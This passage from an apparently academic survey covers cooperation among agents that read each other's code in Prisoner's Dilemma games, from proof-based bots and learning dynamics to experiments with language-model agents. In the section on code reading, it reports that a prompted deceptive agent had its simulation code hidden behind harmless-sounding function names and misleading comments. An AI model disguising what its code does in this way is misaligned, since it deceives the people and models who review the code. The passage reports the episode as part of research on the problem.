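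The equation assumes that the agent updates all its estimates at the same time. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the program it has just used, so its estimates for rare programs can be long out of date. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a variant, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, that corrects for this by making larger updates to the estimates for rarely used programs.

### FairBot and DefectBot

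Let x be the probability of FairBot and 1 − x that of DefectBot, and write L for ln(x/(1 − x)). The learning equation becomes

dL/dt = 2x − τL.

When x is above zero and at most one half, L is zero or negative, so the right-hand side is positive and FairBot gains. A softmax learner always keeps x above zero, so exploration removes the rest point at which everyone defects. The learner can reach exactly one rest point, and FairBot has more than half the probability there at every temperature. That probability is 99.995% at τ = 0.2 and 84% at τ = 1 (own derivation). *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) shows more generally that two softmax learners with two options each always converge to a point where each still uses both options.

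Exploration also shortens FairBot's slow start. Under the replicator equation, FairBot takes about 502 units of time to grow from 0.1% to half the population. With exploration at τ = 0.2, it takes about 8 (own calculation).

### Adding CooperateBot

Exploration replaces the line of resting states between FairBot and CooperateBot with a single point. At τ = 0.2, that point is 45% CooperateBot, 52% FairBot and 3% DefectBot, with an average payoff of 1.92. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian there are −0.19 ± 0.14i, so small disturbances die out, halving about every 4 units of time. The Bendixson–Dulac criterion rules out closed orbits, so every starting mixture of the three programs converges to this point (own derivation).

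As τ approaches zero, the mixture approaches half CooperateBot and half FairBot, with almost no DefectBots. Softmax choice gives equal probabilities to programs that earn the same, and CooperateBot's share of one half is below the two thirds at which DefectBot can invade.

This protection depends on how many programs of each kind the learner can choose from. If it can choose between three CooperateBots that differ only in their comments, it treats them as three separate options and gives each as much probability as any other program with the same payoff. The next table shows the rest points for one version each of FairBot and DefectBot, with τ = 0.2 (own calculations).

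| Versions of CooperateBot | CooperateBot, all versions | FairBot | DefectBot | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 52% | 3% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 51% | 35% | 14% | 1.62 |
| 10 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 1.29 |

Defection becomes more common when there are many ways to write an exploitable program and few ways to write a prover, much as it does in a finite population when FairBot mutants are scarce. The learner could avoid this problem by grouping programs that behave identically before choosing between them.

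### When searching for proofs has a cost

When FairBot loses k per match for its proof search, almost every mixture of these three programs evolves under the replicator equation to a population of only DefectBots. Exploration can reverse this result. With k = 0.1 and one version of each program, the outcome depends on the exploration strength as follows (own derivation).

- Below about 0.017, a population of nearly all DefectBots remains stable.
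- Between about 0.017 and 0.030, no rest point is stable and the mixture cycles indefinitely.
- Above about 0.030, a mostly cooperative mixture is stable, and from k/3, or 0.033, every starting mixture leads to it.

At an exploration strength of τ = 0.035, that mixture is 56% CooperateBot, 36% FairBot and 8% DefectBot, with an average payoff of 1.74. This strength is less than 2% of the payoff from mutual cooperation, but it is enough to keep FairBot and DefectBot from becoming too rare to respond when CooperateBot spreads.

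The costly mixture of CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot needs even less. When FairBot loses e and PrudentBot loses 2e, the replicator equation sends the population on a slow outward spiral. Let c and p be the probabilities of CooperateBot and PrudentBot. With exploration, the trace of the Jacobian is

2cp − 2τ,

and its determinant is positive. The spiral therefore turns inward near the rest point when τ exceeds cp. Without exploration, c is e and p is e/3, so the critical strength is about e²/3. Exploration moves the rest point slightly, which lowers the exact value for e = 0.1 from 0.0033 to 0.0032.

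With e = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the rest point is at 7% CooperateBot, 89% FairBot and 4% PrudentBot. Each turn of the spiral takes about 71 units of time and reduces the distance from the rest point by 40%, whereas without exploration each turn increased it by 25% (own calculations). These results hold for small disturbances, and there may still be lasting cycles farther from the rest point.

Some games don't settle down even when agents explore. When Sato and Crutchfield had two agents with slowly decaying memories play rock-scissors-paper, they found either regular cycles or chaos, depending on the payoffs for ties.

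### Learners that choose the best reply

Some agents switch straight to whatever strategy looks best instead of adjusting their probabilities gradually. In fictitious play, as Cabrales describes it, a player records the opponent's past choices and picks the strategy that would earn most against the recorded frequencies. The player must know what unused strategies would have earned, which it can work out if it has the opponent's code. When several strategies tie for best, the player may choose any of them.

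Let c, f and d be the shares of CooperateBot, FairBot and DefectBot in the record. If d is zero and c is at most two thirds, FairBot and CooperateBot are both best replies, and the choice between them depends on something outside the theory. A single DefectBot in the record makes FairBot better than CooperateBot. FairBot is then the best reply if c is less than 2f, and DefectBot is if c is more than 2f.

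Once DefectBot is the best reply, it stays so forever, because each new DefectBot lengthens the record but leaves the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots unchanged. Players keep choosing DefectBot to exploit CooperateBots that nobody submits any more. Giving less weight to older rounds doesn't help, because it reduces the weights of CooperateBots (c) and FairBots (f) in the same proportion (own derivation). But under the replicator equation, such outbreaks of DefectBot die out.

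A player who always breaks ties in favour of FairBot never falls into this trap. One who prefers the shorter program chooses CooperateBot until c exceeds 2f, then defects permanently. Random tie-breaking can lead to either outcome. Suppose players submit programs one at a time, each replying to all earlier submissions. They toss a coin when FairBot and CooperateBot tie, and choose DefectBot only if it earns strictly more. The chance of permanent defection is then 38% if the record begins with one FairBot and one CooperateBot, and 0.5% if it begins with ten of each (own calculations).

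Best-response learners can also leave defection faster than a population under selection. If the record contains a single FairBot among any number of DefectBots and no CooperateBots, FairBot earns slightly more than 0 and DefectBot earns 0, so every player switches to FairBot at once. If the record contains only DefectBots, FairBot and DefectBot earn the same, and the players' choice again depends on the tie-breaking rule.

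### Proofs about an agent that keeps changing

In all these models the agent learns which program to submit, and the program itself stays fixed during the match. FairBot reads the submitted program, and its proof about that program holds for the whole match. If the opponent is itself the learner, its move depends on what it has learned so far, and a proof about its current version may not apply after its next update.

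Suppose that each update has a 1% probability of permanently turning a cooperative agent into a defector. If FairBot relies on a proof that is n updates old, it earns 2 with probability 0.99ⁿ and otherwise loses 1. Its average payoff exceeds the 0 from mutual defection for proofs up to 109 updates old (own calculation). But if opponents learn that FairBot reuses its proofs, they gain by defecting as soon as they have passed, and the probability of a change won't stay at 1%. FairBot can't see these changes, and Duclaux and colleagues show that such undetectable deviations rule out cooperation in equilibrium. FairBot avoids this by finding a new proof for every match, which requires a new search each time.

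The exploration that stabilises a mixed population also makes each learner's cooperation impossible to prove in advance. Against the softmax learner that submits CooperateBot 45% of the time, FairBot 52% and DefectBot 3%, a FairBot that reads the drawn program cooperates in 97% of matches and earns 1.94 on average. A FairBot that has to decide before the draw can't prove that the learner will cooperate, so it always defects. It then earns 3 from the CooperateBots and nothing from the rest, which averages 1.36 (own calculations). A FairBot that needed only a high enough probability of cooperation would cooperate, but it would sometimes be exploited.

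Some proofs about an agent still hold when the agent learns. If a learner can choose only among CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, it cooperates with FairBot whatever probabilities it has learned, because all three do. FairBot can prove this from the list of programs and the rule that the learner chooses only from that list. The proof fails if DefectBot is added to the list, even if the learner hardly ever chooses DefectBot (own derivation).

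A related question is how agents should learn when they can't work out everything that follows from each other's code. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from a choice that an all-knowing agent can't make consistently. One option gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives a reward of 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its own choice would always want to make the other one.

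Their agents learn from experience instead. At each decision, many hypotheses each recommend an option and promise a reward, and the agent estimates the reward it will receive. The theory requires that, in the long run, the agent not overestimate its rewards on average. It also requires the agent to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, and to reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall far enough short of the promises. An agent can meet both requirements by holding an auction at each decision. Hypotheses bid what they promise, the winner pays its bid and collects the reward, and those that promise too much run out of money. In the example, the agent learns to take the certain 1/2.

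Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though each cares only about the current round. They note that fictitious play and regret-minimising learning rules instead necessarily converge to defection when the agents choose moves. Oesterheld and colleagues' agents never calculate the payoff of options they did not take. Suppose a hypothesis recommends defecting and predicts a payoff of 2.5. If the opponent cooperates whenever the agent tests this recommendation, the prediction holds and cooperation breaks down, but if the opponent defects in enough of those rounds, the hypothesis fails and the agent keeps cooperating (own illustration).

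By the theorem, two agents can converge to an outcome arbitrarily close to any in which each averages more than the payoff it could guarantee itself with a fixed move, which is 0 with the payoffs used here. They could cooperate nearly always, or in only one round out of a hundred. Which outcome they reach depends on how they choose their tests and on whether their tests coincide.

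## Experiments with learning agents that can inspect each other

The learners in the last section chose from a list of prewritten programs. Experimenters have also trained agents that start without any particular rule but could learn to cooperate conditionally, as FairBot does.

### Learners that predict each other

In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020), two agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, adjust their behaviour and play again, 1,000 times in all. The payoffs are 40, 30, 10 and 0. These are the payoffs used here multiplied by ten, plus 10, so the incentives are the same. Each agent consists of four probabilities:

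- the probability that it predicts the opponent's move before choosing its own, which is at most 99.9%
- the probability that it cooperates without predicting
- the probability that it cooperates after predicting cooperation
- the probability that it cooperates after predicting defection

One agent's prediction of another can include the other's prediction of the first, and so on, but the 99.9% limit on predicting ensures that the chain ends. An agent that nearly always predicts the other's action and copies it, and otherwise cooperates, is the ε-grounded FairBot, so the learners could learn that program. The learners use a formula to calculate their predictions from each other's probabilities, without proofs.

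Hutter compares three learning algorithms. A naive learner makes the small change that would most improve its payoff if the opponent stayed the same. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) assumes that the opponent is about to take a learning step too, so it also accounts for how its own behaviour will influence that step. SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping) is a more restrained version of LOLA. LOLA and SOS both have a look-ahead rate, which is the assumed size of the opponent's step. The actual step size is 1.

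The other game is chicken, in which mutual defection pays −30 instead of 10, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

| Learners | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive | Both always defect | One always defects and the other always cooperates |
| Two LOLA | Mutual cooperation is almost certain at a look-ahead rate of about 3 and remains the likeliest outcome at higher rates | Mutual cooperation is the likeliest outcome at some intermediate rates |
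| Two SOS | Much the same as LOLA | Much the same as naive learners |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation yields 30, two LOLA learners with a rate of 1 averaged 28.8 over 100 experiments and two SOS learners averaged 27.0. LOLA did best at a rate of 3, with 29.8, and fell to 23.9 at a rate of 30. Looking ahead can do harm in chicken. With a simplified version of either algorithm and high rates, both learners ended up with −30 because each predicted that its defection would make the other give way.

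Naive learners fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they gain nothing directly from making their own cooperation conditional. Let s be the increase in the opponent's probability of cooperating per unit increase in the learner's own. Each unit increase lowers the learner's payoff by 10 and raises it by 30s through the opponent's response, so cooperating more benefits the learner only if s is above 1/3. At the start, agents respond almost identically to predicted cooperation and predicted defection, so s is close to zero and both learn to defect. A naive learner also raises its cooperation after both predictions if s is above 1/3 and lowers it after both if s is below, so it never learns to cooperate more after predicted cooperation and less after predicted defection (own derivation).

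Hutter also started naive learners close to the ε-grounded FairBot, with the first three probabilities at about 95% and the last at about 5%. They cooperated well at first but began to cooperate less after a few hundred steps. An unconditional cooperator earns 28.5 against such an opponent, while a copy of the opponent earns only about 23.1 (own calculation), because two imperfect conditional cooperators sometimes punish each other without cause. Both learners therefore become more forgiving, until neither has a reason to cooperate.

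This resembles the drift from FairBot to CooperateBot, except that here payoffs drive the first step. Mistakes gave always-cooperate a similar advantage over tit-for-tat in the repeated game. A FairBot with sound proofs and a large enough budget makes no such mistakes when playing copies of itself, so this experiment doesn't show that proof-based cooperation would decay in the same way.

LOLA learners that started from the same point kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps. A LOLA learner that becomes too forgiving can foresee that its opponent will learn to exploit it. When LOLA learners started from random points, both learned to cooperate when they predicted cooperation, but one often defected when it moved without predicting, so it earned slightly more than the other. These learners didn't converge to exact copies of the ε-grounded FairBot.

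A developer's choice of look-ahead rate can also be treated as a strategy. Against LOLA learners with a rate of 3, learners with rates of 1, 10 and 30 earned 29.6, 28.7 and 29.6, while another learner with a rate of 3 earned 29.8. None of the other rates would clearly invade a population with a rate of 3, though most of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison omits naive learners, an obvious mutant to test.

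The main result of Hutter's paper is that transparent reinforcement learners cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they also anticipate each other's learning. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite the paper as showing that transparent reinforcement learners do not converge to cooperative equilibria, which is accurate for naive learners in that game but wrong as a summary of the paper.

Hutter built this anticipation into the algorithm, but it can also emerge from training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) train sequence models, the type of network behind language models, against a varied set of partners. The models learn to infer during an episode what kind of partner they face, and to adapt to it. This makes them open to extortion, because a partner can steer an agent that adapts. When agents try to steer each other, the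 mutual pressure leads them to learn to cooperate.

These agents infer how a partner behaves from its moves, without reading its code or proving anything about it. Their training includes a variety of partners, so once a population consists only of cooperators, new members might no longer learn how to respond to anyone else (own observation).

### Learners that see only how similar they are

Predicting an opponent requires access to its whole policy. This is awkward if both agents are large neural networks, because at least one would have to process a network as large as itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) give each agent only a single number that measures how different the two policies are.

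In their simplest example, each policy receives a number equal to the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and it cooperates if that number is at most its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate and, with the payoffs used here, earn 2 each. A player who lowers the threshold to 0.9 defects in 20% of matches, but the opponent then defects in 10%, and the player's average falls to 1.9. Raising the threshold to 1.1 instead reduces the average to 1.7, because the player still always cooperates while the opponent defects in 10% of matches (own calculations).

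Mutual cooperation is a strict equilibrium of this game. Unlike a FairBot population, a population at this equilibrium keeps out mutants that are too lenient, because the game's measure of difference compares the policies themselves, and these mutants differ from the residents as much as mutants that are too strict. If the measure compared only the moves the two players make against each other, an unconditional cooperator would be indistinguishable from a resident.

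Policies with a threshold of 1 can also invade defectors with thresholds of 0 or below, since they defect against those defectors and cooperate with copies of themselves (own derivation). Learning such a policy from scratch is harder. To test this, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues made cooperation a complicated task. Each player's move is a mathematical function produced by a neural network. The closer the function is to one target function, the more the player cooperates, and the closer it is to another, the more the player defects. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection gives each −5. The two networks took turns training, each against the other's current version.

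In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar opponents is the best reply to another policy of that kind, but against a network that ignores similarity, any policy that defects is a best reply. Neither network can therefore gain by changing first. In a population, rare conditional cooperators sometimes meet one another, which is how FairBot begins to spread among defectors. This cannot happen when two networks train only against each other (own observation).

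Pretraining solved much of this problem. Each network first trained to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. In all 28 pretrained runs, the networks learned to cooperate at low difference values and to move towards defection at high ones. The networks then trained against each other, and 26 of the 28 runs ended in a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, which is 56% of the way from the payoff for mutual defection to the payoff for mutual cooperation.

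The networks were almost fully cooperative after pretraining, then quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues warn that distinguishing copies of itself from random networks may not prepare an agent for trained opponents that don't cooperate. LOLA could also learn this kind of cooperation, but less reliably. None of these agents proves anything, and their only information about the opponent is the difference value.

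*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave language models similarity scores without training the models to use them. Nine models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma at scores from 0% to 100%, with ten answers for each setting. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the score rose, six of the nine went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

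GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often when the score was 80%, in seven out of ten answers, and less often at higher scores.

There is a reasonable argument for cooperating at a high score. If the score is the probability that the other player would make the same change of move as you, cooperating has the higher expected payoff above 50% in their game and above a third (own calculation) with the payoffs used here. But many models also responded to scores that carried no such information. When the prompt said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, of the five models tested, treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

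A population that cooperates on the basis of a label can be exploited by defectors that carry the label, as with a secret handshake. When Kundu and colleagues measured how similar five of the models were, most scores lay between 62% and 99%, even though one of them, GPT-5.4 mini, had defected at every score. A model that cooperates at a score of 80% would lose to a defector that gives the same answers to the test questions (own observation). The models did not read each other's code or prove anything about each other, and the experiment did not follow a population over time, so it shows only how these particular models respond to a signal.

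### Language models that write programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents come closest to playing a program game. They write Python programs that receive the opponent's source code as input at runtime.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models can understand such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether the strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right for 88% of the programs after the experimenters removed comments and class names, and for 84% after they replaced all names with meaningless text. Models made more errors on programs that choose at random.

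An agent that reads its opponents this well can play much as FairBot does, but without FairBot's guarantee against exploitation. Suppose that a reader misjudges 12% of its opponents in either direction, independently of what the opponent does. Its average payoff is then -0.12 against a DefectBot and 1.76 against another reader. Such readers would have to make up about 8% of the population before they could spread among DefectBots (own calculation). FairBot has no such threshold if searching for proofs doesn't reduce its payoff, while tit-for-tat needs 5.6% in ten-round matches.

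In the main experiment, two agents built on the language model Kimi-K2 revised their programs over ten rounds. In each round, the programs played a ten-move match of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before writing a new program, each agent saw the opponent's previous program and the history of play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated every pairing ten times with different random seeds.

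Each agent was given one of three instructions. Payoff-seekers had only to maximise their score. Cooperative agents had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent wherever it helped, including in how they wrote their code.

The same agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. The cooperative policy is therefore to collect only coins of one's own colour.

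| | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the programs | Falls from round to round | Rises, with a slight drop at the end |
| Use of the opponent's code by the program | Highest in the first round, then drops sharply | Highest in the first round, then drops sharply |
| Outcome under the replicator equation | All-cooperative and all-deceptive populations are both stable | Payoff-seekers take over from every starting mixture |

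Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other types did, but they did not score much better than those opponents. Cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to both other types. They mostly wrote defensive programs.

To measure code reading, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how each program used the text of its opponent. In the first round, the agent had no earlier opponent program to study, so any reading had to be done by its program. From the second round on, the agent itself could study the opponent's last program and write a reply to it (own observation). Another language model classified only 9.9% of the later programs as having no link to what the opponent had done before. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents came to prefer simple variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to the moves of the match and need no access to code.

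This limits what we can conclude about transparency from the stable cooperative population. Measuring the effect of reading code would require running the same agents without access to it. The replicator equation here also describes competition between three instructions, not between individual programs. An all-cooperative population is stable if agents with the other two instructions earn less in it, but agents that all have the cooperative instruction could still drift towards more trusting programs (own observation).

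A smaller experiment with the language model DeepSeek-V3 tested whether independently written programs can recognise each other. Two agents each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar programs, without being able to agree on the text. Across ten pairs, in matches of 20 moves, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a move in which both had cooperated, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases. CliqueBots written separately would have defected throughout. However, this was an easy case, because the instructions suggested starting cooperatively and the same model wrote both programs from the same prompt. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no matches between these programs and defectors that imitate them.

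*RevengeBench* (2026) tests more cleanly how much access to a program's code helps a challenger beat it. The challenger plays five rounds of 30 simulations against a fixed program and can revise its own code after each round. It sees either no opponent code, a reconstruction based on the opponent's behaviour, or the actual code. Because the opponent never changes, this design cannot measure whether cooperation between two adapting programs would last.

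### Why reading code is not the same as proving something about it

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner state that they did not use formal verification. Their programs could search the opponent's text for patterns or parse its structure, and they had modules for arithmetic and random numbers but no theorem prover. A program might look for the command to defect, or count how often the words "cooperate" and "defect" occur. A defector can pass such a test by writing its code differently.

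One deceptive agent's strategy in the Coin Game was to simulate the opponent's next move and choose the most profitable reply. The agent instructed the programmer to hide the simulation behind harmless-sounding function names and describe it in comments as a slightly improved simple rule. Such names and comments can mislead a language model or a person, but they don't affect a sound proof about what the program outputs.

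The argument that FairBot is neutrally stable relies on sound proofs, whereas Kimi-K2 reads code and can misread it. The experiments with Kimi-K2 therefore don't test FairBot's protection against defectors, and a failure to cooperate in them wouldn't refute the argument.

Duclaux and colleagues have the proofs that these experiments lack, but the programs in their library are fixed and don't learn.

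To combine the two approaches, agents would have to write programs that others can prove things about with the resources available in every match. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether code written by language models can meet machine-checked safety proofs. Cooper and colleagues suggest that in some games between language models, the program could be a prompt that a person writes and a model interprets. A proof that such a program cooperates would have to cover the model as well as the prompt.
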